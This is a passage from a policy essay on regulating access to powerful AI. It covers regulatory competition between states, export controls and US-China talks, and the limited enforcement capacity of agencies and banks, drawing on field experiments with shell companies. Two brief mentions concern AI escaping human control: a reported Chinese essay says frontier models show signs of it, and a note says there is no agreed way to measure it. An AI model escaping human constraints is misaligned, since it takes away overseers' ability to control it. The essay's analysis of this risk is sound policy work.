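4. Governments cannot bind one another. Each might stay strict if the others did, but none can make the others keep a promise.

The argument needs all four. If an activity is tied to one place, for example, its government can regulate it without losing it.

### A model with two states

A small model shows how the premises work together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not measure anything real.

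Two states, A and B, each choose a strict or a loose gate. If only one is loose, it gains business worth *b* from the other. A loose state suffers harm *h* at home, such as fraud by people a strict gate would have stopped. It also imposes harm *s* on the other state, because some of those people operate across the border. If both states are strict, each gets 0. If both are loose, no business moves, and each gets −*h* − *s* because it suffers harm from its own loose gate and from the other's.

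With *b* = 3, *h* = 2 and *s* = 4, the results are:

| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | A 0, B 0 | A −7, B 1 |
| A loose | A 1, B −7 | A −6, B −6 |

If B is strict, A gets 0 by staying strict and 3 − 2 = 1 by loosening. If B is loose, A gets −3 − 4 = −7 by staying strict and −2 − 4 = −6 by loosening. Either way, A gains *b* − *h* by loosening. B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both states loosen and get −6, although each would get 0 if both stayed strict.

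The harm to the neighbour, *s*, is the largest number in the example but has no effect on either state's decision, because A suffers from B's loose rules whatever A does, and A ignores the harm it causes B. If *s* were 40, both states would still loosen, and the outcome would be far worse.

Greater harm at home can remove the incentive to loosen. Suppose an incident raises *h* to 5, or shows officials that it was already 5. If the rival is strict, loosening now gives 3 − 5 = −2, while staying strict gives 0. If the rival is loose, loosening gives −9, while staying strict gives −7. Each state is better off strict whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty to stay strict. American officials' reaction to Mythos looks a bit like this, since they began to discuss licences without any promise from China.

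States can also escape the dilemma because they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each state keeps its rules strict as long as the other does, and loosens them permanently if the other breaks the agreement. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 6 in every later year. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one. Cheating is worthwhile only if 1 is greater than 6*d*/(1 − *d*), that is, if *d* is below one seventh. Even a rather short-sighted government would therefore keep the agreement if each side can see the other cheat. This condition is hard to meet because a government can keep a strict rule in law and quietly stop enforcing it.

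The model treats every gain for one state as a loss for the other, but a looser gate can also let people start businesses that would not otherwise exist anywhere, so two governments that both loosen may simply be correcting gates that were too strict. The model also gives each state one gate for everybody, but real governments can be loose with their own citizens and strict with a rival's.

### Delaware and California

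The law professor William Cary described a *race to the bottom* among American states in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). An American company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and the law of the state it chooses governs relations between its managers and shareholders. New Jersey attracted companies with a lenient law in the 1890s, and Delaware copied it. When Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened New Jersey's law, Delaware replaced New Jersey as the leading home for large companies. Cary argued that Delaware kept its lead by favouring managers, who choose where to incorporate, and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

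A race of this kind needs three conditions: moving is easy, the state earns something from each arrival, and much of the harm occurs elsewhere. Shell companies meet all three. An owner can pick a state and file online, the registrar collects a fee, and anyone the company defrauds may live on another continent.

Ralph Winter replied to Cary in 1977 that investors pay less for shares when the law lets managers cheat them, so states have a reason to offer good law. Even if that is true for large public companies, this incentive does not protect the victims of an anonymous shell company, because they never buy its shares.

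David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes the opposite movement, the *California effect*, in which strict rules spread. California set stricter car emission standards than the rest of the country. Carmakers would not give up such a large market, so they built cars that met the standards, which other states later adopted. The effect depends on a market too valuable to leave, a rule that covers everything sold there wherever it was made, and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in two. Firms that already comply may then want other states to adopt the rule, so that their competitors have to pay for it too. In the model, *b* falls towards zero, because a firm that must still meet the strict state's rule to sell there gains little by moving to a loose state.

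Cary's theory therefore fits company registers, which apply where somebody forms a company. Vogel's fits product rules such as the EU's AI Act, which covers AI systems sold in the EU even if the developer is in California. But software often doesn't meet Vogel's third condition, because a developer can often withhold a model from one region or delay its release there at little cost. Anthropic's shutdown in June was an exception, because offering one version was briefly cheaper than offering two, and a rule meant for foreigners unintentionally affected Americans too.

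Political scientists disagree about how common races to the bottom are. Daniel Drezner calls the idea a myth, arguing that governments also answer to voters, that rules seldom cost enough to make firms move, and that large economies can set terms for business. Davies and Vadlamannati studied labour standards across countries and found that governments compete more by enforcing existing laws weakly than by passing weaker ones. If that also applies to identity and licensing checks, comparing statutes will miss much of the competition.

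Competition between states does not explain the changes to company registers well. Britain tightened its register even though British companies are easy to form from abroad, and the US Treasury did not cite the risk of losing companies to other countries among its reasons for the American exemption.

### Europe delays some duties and adds a ban

The EU offers better evidence for rivalry. Its AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

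The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 as part of a drive to simplify digital rules and help European firms compete, as the rivalry argument predicts. But the technical standards for how companies should comply were also late, and a government with no rivals might have waited for them too. The duties remain law, and a second postponement after the standards are ready would be much stronger evidence of a race.

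The same amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The two-state model can account for a single law that delays high-risk rules and bans nudification apps, whereas a simple race to the bottom would not produce both. High-risk rules cover valuable software that European companies want to build and sell, so *b* is large. Hardly any government wants to attract nudification apps, and many of the apps' victims are local, so *b* is close to zero and *h* is high.

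### China turns towards legislation

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a ‘safety valve’* (2026). In the same month *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

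China, the rival that American officials most often cite as a reason not to slow down, is moving towards more rules. The evidence so far is an announcement and an essay rather than a law, and the legislation may promote the industry as much as restrain it.

China's regulation of AI was never uniformly loose. Since 2023, many companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. US federal law has no similar requirement for American developers. China also has a national network identity system for internet users.

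China's rules have a different purpose from the ones American critics of AI want. Much of the security assessment concerns political content, and the government has let Chinese laboratories give their best models away as open weights, so a foreign user can download one without passing any Chinese check. For that user, China's controls are looser than America's, even though Chinese citizens face stricter checks than Americans do.

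### Customers can switch without moving

Open-weight models make it much easier for activity to move between countries. The three enzyme founders can get around an American developer's identity check without leaving Delaware, by downloading a Chinese model and running it on rented computers. Their company stays in the United States, but the American developer loses a customer.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on how widely US companies use Chinese AI models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), both start-ups and large companies are adopting them. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

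The House report attributes the adoption of Chinese models to price, ease of customisation and good performance, which would attract customers even if Washington had not restricted American models in June. Showing that the June cut-off pushed users towards Chinese models would require usage figures from before and after 12 June for the customers who lost access. The report shows that a substitute exists and that ordinary companies find it good enough.

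The chairs also warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years. If they are right, a company that rebuilds its software around another model during even a short interruption may not switch back when the first one is available again.

Their remedy was to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. The August framework exempts open models, so American officials have so far responded to competition from open models by leaving American ones alone and proposing limits on Chinese ones. A limit on federal contractors would not apply to the three founders, who could keep using Qwen or Kimi.

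### Stricter gates for foreigners

Rivalry can also tighten gates, when a government uses them to deny a rival something valuable. The United States has tried this with rented computing power since before the current wave of AI rules.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have collected details such as each customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and reported any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. To know which customers were foreign, they would have had to ask every customer for some information, including Americans.

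The Commerce proposal was based partly on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 and partly on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The comment period closed in April 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left the 2021 order on customer identity in place.

Commerce has instead reached cloud customers through controls on chips. Its first step in 2026 eased those controls but added conditions. From 15 January, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, and began to decide case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. The combined processing performance of the exported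 chips may not exceed half that of the chips shipped to American customers. The exporter must also describe how the final recipient will check its own customers' identities, and must name any intended remote users in China and certain other countries.

On 31 May BIS reminded exporters that, under a rule from November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if it receives them in another country. Greenberg Traurig explain that this requirement remained in force after the decision in May 2025 not to enforce new compliance duties from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. However, a Chinese laboratory could still rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, for example in Malaysia, because it would not receive the chips itself.

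A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close that gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction.

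The main legal doubt about the June order to Anthropic is whether remote use is an export. The design avoids this doubt because the licence depends on what a data centre does with chips already under export control.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot makes the open-weight Kimi models, so stricter chip controls could eventually leave small groups everywhere with weaker free models to download.

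The United States is harmed too, because its chip makers lose sales and China has more reason to build its own chips. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The November rule requires a data centre to find out which company ultimately owns each large customer. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. A Chinese laboratory that rents through a new Delaware company still counts as Chinese under the rule, but Treasury's own exemption from the ownership register leaves federal investigators without an ownership report to check.

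Washington gave up some business to slow a rival, so the premise that governments value the activity more than the harm avoided doesn't fit decisions like this one. Bessent's remark about the biggest risk helps explain both halves of the policy, because a government that mainly fears falling behind will be lenient with its own developers and strict with its rival's. Small groups in third countries have the least influence over the policy. If the three founders lived in Bangkok, their local cloud provider would need an American licence for its chips, while an American-owned competitor in the same city might not.

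### Talks about groups that belong to neither state

The United States and China have begun to test whether states can bind one another. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations at the May 2026 Beijing summit discussed a protocol of best practices to stop "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. In the interview where he announced the plan, Bessent also insisted on keeping the American lead and not stifling innovation.

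Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. In its statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry spoke of promoting development and improving governance and did not mention non-state groups.

Such an agreement should be easier to reach than one on AI in general. Neither country gains business by letting a terrorist group or a fraud ring use its models, so *b* is close to zero, and both could suffer from an attack. For a similar reason, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries while building thousands of their own.

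But the talks turned to other subjects. In September the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and both sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the White House that month, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The American fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

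Trump said he did not want to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent expected the US-China dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. At the summit in Shenzhen later that month, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent announced one agreement afterwards, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

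Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have published a protocol on non-state groups. An alert channel could still help, because in the repeated version of the model each side has to see what the other is doing. Washington could use it to tell Beijing that something had gone wrong in an American laboratory, and Beijing could do the same for a Chinese one, but the channel would not oblige either government to check who uses an AI model.

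Open weights are probably the hardest obstacle to a real protocol. Criminals and terrorists can download an open-weight model the day it is released, so the two governments would have to restrict the release itself. That would require China to limit one of its most successful ways of winning foreign users, and the United States to reverse the exemption it granted in August. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

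## Enforcement capacity

If Trump and Xi agree to keep criminals away from the most powerful AI models, checking who uses them will still fall to agencies with limited staff and to private gatekeepers that would often rather make the sale. *Enforcement capacity* is the staff, information, legal powers and tools a state can use to make people and companies follow its rules. It is one part of *state capacity*, a government's general ability to achieve its goals, which also covers tasks such as collecting taxes and running schools.

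### Commanding and carrying out

In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. *Despotic power* is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with the rest of society. *Infrastructural power* is their ability to reach into society and carry out their decisions across the whole territory. A state can have a lot of one and little of the other. An ancient emperor could have a courtier killed at will, but he had little idea what most of his subjects earned. A modern democratic government needs legal grounds to act against anyone, yet it knows the income of nearly every employee and withholds tax from their wages.

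The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic shows the difference on a small scale. The order took effect within hours, but Anthropic could not carry it out as written because it had no way to exclude only foreign nationals.

Governments get much of their infrastructural power over money from private firms. Bank employees and software deal with everyone who opens an account, most of whom never meet an official. A state can therefore enforce a rule on millions of people with a few hundred officials, provided the banks apply the rule and the officials can tell when they don't.

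### From seeing an attempt to winning in court

To stop somebody who should not pass a gate, an enforcer has to see the attempt, judge it correctly, act on that judgement and defend the action if sued. Suppose a fraudster wants an account for a shell company (one with no real business). If he uses a payment service that no rule covers, no enforcer sees the attempt. At a bank, an employee or a program has to detect that the named owner is a stand-in. The bank then has to turn him away, and a regulator has to penalise banks that let such people in, though a court may overturn the penalty.

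If each of these four tasks succeeds nine times in ten, all four succeed only about two thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

American agencies have had a harder time in court since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that formal rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly use guidance and informal enforcement instead. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic fits that description. But informal pressure doesn't work on fraud rings, because it depends on the target wanting to stay on good terms with Washington.

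### Why repeated attempts matter

Most gates let people try again. A small model illustrates how much this matters, though its numbers do not measure any real gate.

Suppose a rule covers 80% of attempts, and gatekeepers refuse 70% of the unqualified applicants they see. The gate then stops 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of unqualified attempts. If an unqualified person makes five independent attempts with the same odds, all five fail with probability 0.56⁵, or about 6%, so that person gets through at least once about 94% of the time. The government could truthfully report that the gate stops most attempts, even though nearly everyone who tries five times gets in.

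To keep an actor's chance of getting through at least once to 10%, a gate would have to stop about 98% of attempts if the actor makes five, and 99.5% if the actor makes twenty.

AI matters here mainly because it makes each attempt less work. An AI agent can prepare twenty different applications in an afternoon. Governments can respond by raising fees. Britain raised its online fee for forming a company from £12 to £50 in 2024 and to £100 in February 2026. Forming forty companies now costs £4,000 instead of £480, which might deter someone who forms companies in bulk for small frauds but not someone who expects to steal £1 million.

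The model assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they often aren't. An evader who knows which fifth of the routes the rule leaves out will use one of them and get through on her first attempt.

Gatekeepers' decisions are also not independent when they share information, and this time that helps the enforcer. Suppose that once one covered gatekeeper refuses the actor, all the other covered gatekeepers do too. The table shows her chance of getting through at least once.

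| | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% coverage, no sharing | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% coverage, sharing | 77% | 99% |
| Full coverage, no sharing | 83% | 99.9% |
| Full coverage, sharing | 30% | 30% |

Sharing information alone does little to stop someone who can make twenty attempts, because she eventually finds an uncovered route, and full coverage alone does even less. With both in place, attempts after the first don't improve her chances.

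Gatekeepers can share refusals only if they can tell when two applications come from the same person. Britain's personal codes for company directors help with this. The United States, however, plans to delete the ownership records that American companies filed, which would make this harder. Even with a good identifier, a fraudster can start again with a clean record by recruiting a new stand-in.

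Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks voluntarily share information about suspected money laundering. One reason for caution is that sharing also spreads mistakes. If each bank wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants, independently of the others, the chance that five banks all refuse the three enzyme founders is about 3 in 10 million. If every bank copies the first bank's refusal, the chance rises to 5%.

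### Asking thousands of firms for an untraceable company

The best evidence on how often gatekeepers refuse comes from researchers who posed as customers. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports two rounds of such a test on firms that set up companies for clients. These firms are supposed to identify their customers because international rules require that somebody be able to trace a shell company to its real owner.

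In the first round, in 2010 and 2011, the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants from different countries and emailed about 3,800 firms in more than 170 jurisdictions, without telling them it was a study. In each email, the consultant asked to form a company, said he wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential, and asked about the price and the identity documents required. Of 7,146 approaches, 616 produced an offer to form a company with no identification, which is about 9% of all approaches and 22% of those that got a reply.

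The researchers' "Dodgy Shopping Count" is the average number of firms a customer has to approach before one offers an untraceable company. It was 11 in the first round and 10 in the second, in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many governments had tightened their rules. The drop is too small to show that untraceable companies had become easier to get, especially as the two samples of firms differed, but there was no sign that they had become harder to get.

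The count provides real data for the repeated-attempt model. If one approach in ten succeeds, the chance of at least one offer is about 65% after ten emails and more than 99% after fifty. These figures assume the firms answer independently, which seems reasonable for thousands of unconnected businesses with no shared list of refused customers.

Firms in rich countries complied least. In the first round, a customer seeking a company without identification would have needed more than 25 approaches in offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands, 12 in developing countries and only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose governments wrote many of the rules. American firms seldom answered, but 274 of their 660 replies offered a company without identification. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in OECD countries complied less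 than those in developing countries or tax havens.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues also scored the written rules of 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. Where they could compare the 2010 scores with firms' behaviour, stricter rules were associated with better compliance and accounted for about 17% of the variation in compliance. The United States was an outlier, with firms that complied much less than its written rules would suggest.

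The researchers also varied the emails at random to test what changed the answers. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that citing international law had no significant effect overall, while offering to pay extra made firms less likely to comply. According to BYU News, firms became less willing to allow anonymity if the email mentioned the IRS, the American tax authority, or if the customer looked like a front for terrorist finance. Firms apparently worry more about a named agency that can audit them than about a rule with no obvious enforcer, so staff and penalties probably matter more than additional standards.

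### Banks and risky customers

An untraceable company is of limited use without a bank account, so the researchers tested banks next. Under international rules, banks are supposed to take a *risk-based approach*, checking dangerous-looking customers more closely than harmless ones.

For the study reported in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman legally formed 12 companies and approached about 5,000 banks three times each, along with about 7,000 intermediary firms that help clients open accounts. Some of the companies came from tax havens such as the British Virgin Islands, and others from places with a high risk of corruption, such as Papua New Guinea (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). The researchers also varied the wording of the emails and the amount of past business they claimed for each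 company, from $500,000 to $30 million. Before the results were in, they asked 116 scholars for predictions, and the scholars expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks offered accounts to high-risk and low-risk companies at almost the same rate, and asked both for proper identification almost equally often. A larger turnover made no difference either, so greed does not explain the result. The researchers suspect that banks follow fixed routines whoever is asking.

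The test has limits. About three quarters of the banks did not answer even an innocuous preliminary email, and a bank that offers an account by email might look harder at the customer's forms before opening it. But a check that treats dangerous and harmless customers alike mostly screens out people who give up easily, and filling in forms does not deter AI agents.

### How much criminal money gets caught

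Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the anti-money-laundering system as a whole affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) reports the sums behind this estimate, with authorities intercepting about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Other estimates are higher but still very small. The United Nations put the share seized at 0.2% in 2011, according to FREE Policy Briefs, and Europol's figure for 2016 was 1.1%, according to interest.co.nz.

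The $3 trillion estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings cannot be definitive. In Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes*, one expert called such global totals "statistical pornography". Joffe Trust's *Measuring the Scale of UK Money Laundering* (2026) describes the official British figure, "hundreds of billions", as too broad to be useful. Even if criminals made only $1 trillion, though, authorities would have intercepted just 0.3% of it.

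A more serious objection is that seizures are the wrong thing to count. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that controls work mainly by making crime more expensive. If a drug dealer has to pay a launderer a tenth of his takings, the controls cost him far more than a 0.1% risk of seizure does, and some crimes stop being profitable. The objection is especially strong for gates, because when a bank turns a fraudster away, there is no account to seize money from. Criminals can avoid some of the laundering cost, though, by spending their cash directly.

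Measuring how much crime would occur without the controls would settle the matter, but neither side has done so. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, are more cautious than Pol. They call the system complicated and expensive and say it "seems far from effective", but concede that effectiveness is hard to measure.

FATF tries to measure enforcement capacity country by country. Its assessors examine statistics and cases, interview officials and firms, and grade each country on eleven outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. When FATF reviewed its grades for 120 countries in 2022, 97% had a low or moderate grade for how well private firms prevented laundering. Only 9% met its standard for effective ownership transparency. Findley, Gullo and colleagues quote FATF's executive secretary as saying in 2019 that preventive measures at banks had "a 100% failure rate" because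 people went through the motions.

FATF's grades broadly match the results of the field experiments for American companies, whose ownership transparency FATF again rated low in December 2026. The match is weaker for Britain. FATF gave Britain its second-highest grade for ownership transparency in 2018, although the British register did not verify filings and contained an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Assessors who talk to officials and read files can miss ways that an ordinary customer can evade the rules.

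### The people who would do the work

Five public bodies matter most for the gates on AI-empowered actors. Their figures come from different years, some two or three years ago, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Body | Resources | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), export controls | $191 million in 2025, $235 million in 2026 | About 38,000 licence applications in 2023, at an average of 38 days each |
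| Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) | About 300 staff, $190 million in 2024 | 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Tests of frontier models from a handful of developers |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | General-purpose AI models across the EU |
| UK Companies House | Well over 1,000 staff | More than 5 million companies, over 800,000 new ones a year |

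Licensing systems can quickly become backlogged. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres has added to the bureau's work. As recently as 2024, a single BIS officer abroad covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since raised the budget, but checking who really owns a data centre's largest customer requires local knowledge, which takes time to build even with more money.

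FinCEN's employees don't try to read every suspicious activity report, as each of them would have to read about 60 per working day. Banks file the reports into a database, which police and other agencies search when they already have a suspect. This makes the reports more useful for building a case than for stopping someone nobody has noticed yet.

Companies House processes more than 3,000 new companies on an average working day. It relies on software for nearly all of them, so its enforcement capacity depends mostly on the quality of that software and the number of investigators who can follow up on what it finds.

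CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, has far fewer cases, but each is much harder. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that CAISI could not block a release under this proposal, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The gate therefore "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI could test only two models at once and developers finished five in a month, developers could release some of them before testing was complete.

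Khan also found that the proposal depends on measurements that do not exist yet. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model could escape human control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Definitions can also take years to settle. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report.

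The federal government has trouble carrying out even the rules it sets for itself. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) cites a review that found public evidence of implementation for fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have met others without publishing the evidence, but if outsiders can't tell which requirements have been met, Congress probably can't either.

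The EU AI Office has stronger formal powers, since the AI Act lets it demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A fine that size would give a large developer a strong reason to go to court, and the office would then need lawyers and engineers who can defend a technical judgement against the people who built the model.

### Four kinds of AI rule and how each breaks down

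More staff would help, but some rules are hard to enforce however many people work on them. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the technology exists to comply with disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing rules, and whether a public body could run each one.

Disclosure rules can require information that nobody can collect. For example, many proposals would have developers watermark AI-generated content so that people can recognise it, but researchers dispute whether reliable watermarks for text are possible. Where companies can supply the information, an agency still needs experts to check it.

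*Registration*, which looks easier because the state only keeps a list, still poses the technical problem of deciding who belongs on it. Rules often use the amount of computation that went into training a model as a proxy for danger, but smaller models keep catching up with earlier, larger ones, and users can make a model more capable after its release by training it further or connecting it to other software. The state also has to enforce registration. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States have to record their results in a federal database, but a study of a sample of trials found that almost 55% broke the rules. Officials avoided imposing the penalties, which could reach thousands of dollars a day.

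*Licensing* needs a standard that a product must meet before release. A crash test works because cars have a known use and the test can imitate a real accident. A general-purpose model has no single use, so a regulator has to guess what people will do with it. Developers also change their models constantly, and someone has to decide which changes need a new licence. The Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices with AI by August 2024, so licensing AI is possible where the task is narrow. Even for these devices, the agency has had to create a way to approve some future changes in advance.

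*Auditing* moves much of the work to private experts. But AI auditors have few agreed standards to apply, their profession is very young, and, like other auditors, they may depend on their clients for fees. These problems will matter for the audits that Illinois law and the AI companies' accord with President Trump call for.

Vague definitions and a shortage of government experts weaken all four kinds of rule. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* adds that a licensing agency and its standards would take months, if not years, to set up.

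Guha and colleagues' concern about the volume of registrations is now partly out of date. They worried that regulators would be overwhelmed, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face already held over 120,000 models. Khan counts only about five frontier developers, so licensing the most capable closed models would require few decisions. Regulators would still face too many registrations if the rule also covered modified versions of open-weight models, which anyone can make.

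Their most useful suggestion for gates is to ask first whether the harm has a better choke point than the AI model. To prevent biological weapons, for example, officials could investigate DNA-making laboratories that haven't joined the industry's screening group, instead of trying to control every model that might give advice. In 2024 they doubted that models added much danger here, and models have improved enormously since. But the suggestion applies even if models now add more danger, because there are far fewer DNA suppliers to inspect than copies of an open model.

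Guha and colleagues also recommend mandatory reporting of serious incidents, which requires fewer experts than licensing, and a public body to oversee auditors, like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Officials would learn from both measures where a gate is failing, though neither stops a dangerous user in advance.

### Enforcers have AI too

One counterargument is that AI makes enforcement easier too. A program can read every suspicious activity report, which 300 people cannot. It can also compare a new company with millions of others and find that forty of them have the same phone number or oddly similar business plans.

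Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) will be a large test of enforcement capacity. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the FCA expects to take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 more businesses, including law and accountancy firms and the firms that set up companies. About two dozen professional bodies now share that supervision. The FCA already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 businesses. It plans to use generative AI to streamline supervision, authorise firms faster and sort the information firms send. In June its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day.

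These are plans and early uses, and the FCA does not seem to have published measured results yet. The clearest official figures come from an older kind of AI and a different task. The US Treasury said in October 2024 that it had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments over the previous year, up from about $650 million the year before. It credited $1 billion of this to machine learning that found cheque fraud faster. However, Treasury made these gains on its own payments, where it could see every cheque and stop one without asking a bank or a court.

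The repeated-attempt model shows that AI would help gatekeepers more by recognising repeat applicants than by judging each application slightly better. Suppose better software raises the share of unqualified applicants that gatekeepers refuse from 70% to 90%, with coverage still at 80%. The gate then stops 72% of attempts instead of 56%, but someone who makes five attempts still gets through 81% of the time, and someone who uses AI to make twenty almost certainly succeeds. Software could recognise her at the second bank she tries, but only if the law covers both banks and lets them share information, and AI cannot extend the law's coverage.

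False alarms are another limit. If 1 in 1,000 of Britain's 800,000 new companies each year belonged to a criminal, a program that flagged 90% of those and only 2% of the honest ones would flag 720 criminal companies and about 16,000 honest ones. More than 95% of its alarms would be false, and people would have to check them, or honest founders might lose their companies. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that compliance officers increasingly need to recognise when not to trust a machine's output.

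If the banks in these experiments ignored risk because their employees follow a fixed routine, software that weighs the facts of each case could do much better. But a bank could also train the software on its old checklist and make the same mistakes faster. Regulators could check by sending test applications to banks that use AI, as Findley and colleagues did with their emails, and NIST will soon run similar tests on DNA suppliers. The tests would cost little, since AI can write the applications, and would show officials how often a gate fails without waiting for a criminal to get through.

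AI helps less with later tasks such as closing a company or fining a bank, which require legal authority and people who can defend the decision to a judge. If software finds ten times as many suspects but the number of investigators and lawyers stays the same, most of the extra cases will wait. A government could clear the backlog by letting software refuse people automatically, but this would also remove much of the protection against a state enforcing its rules too effectively.

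## Whether tighter gates protect established firms

Honest applicants must spend some time and money to pass any gate, and a large company can usually spare both more easily than a small one. A rule meant to stop criminals can therefore also protect *incumbents*, firms already established in a market. A rule causes *entrenchment* when it makes those who already hold market or state power harder to displace.

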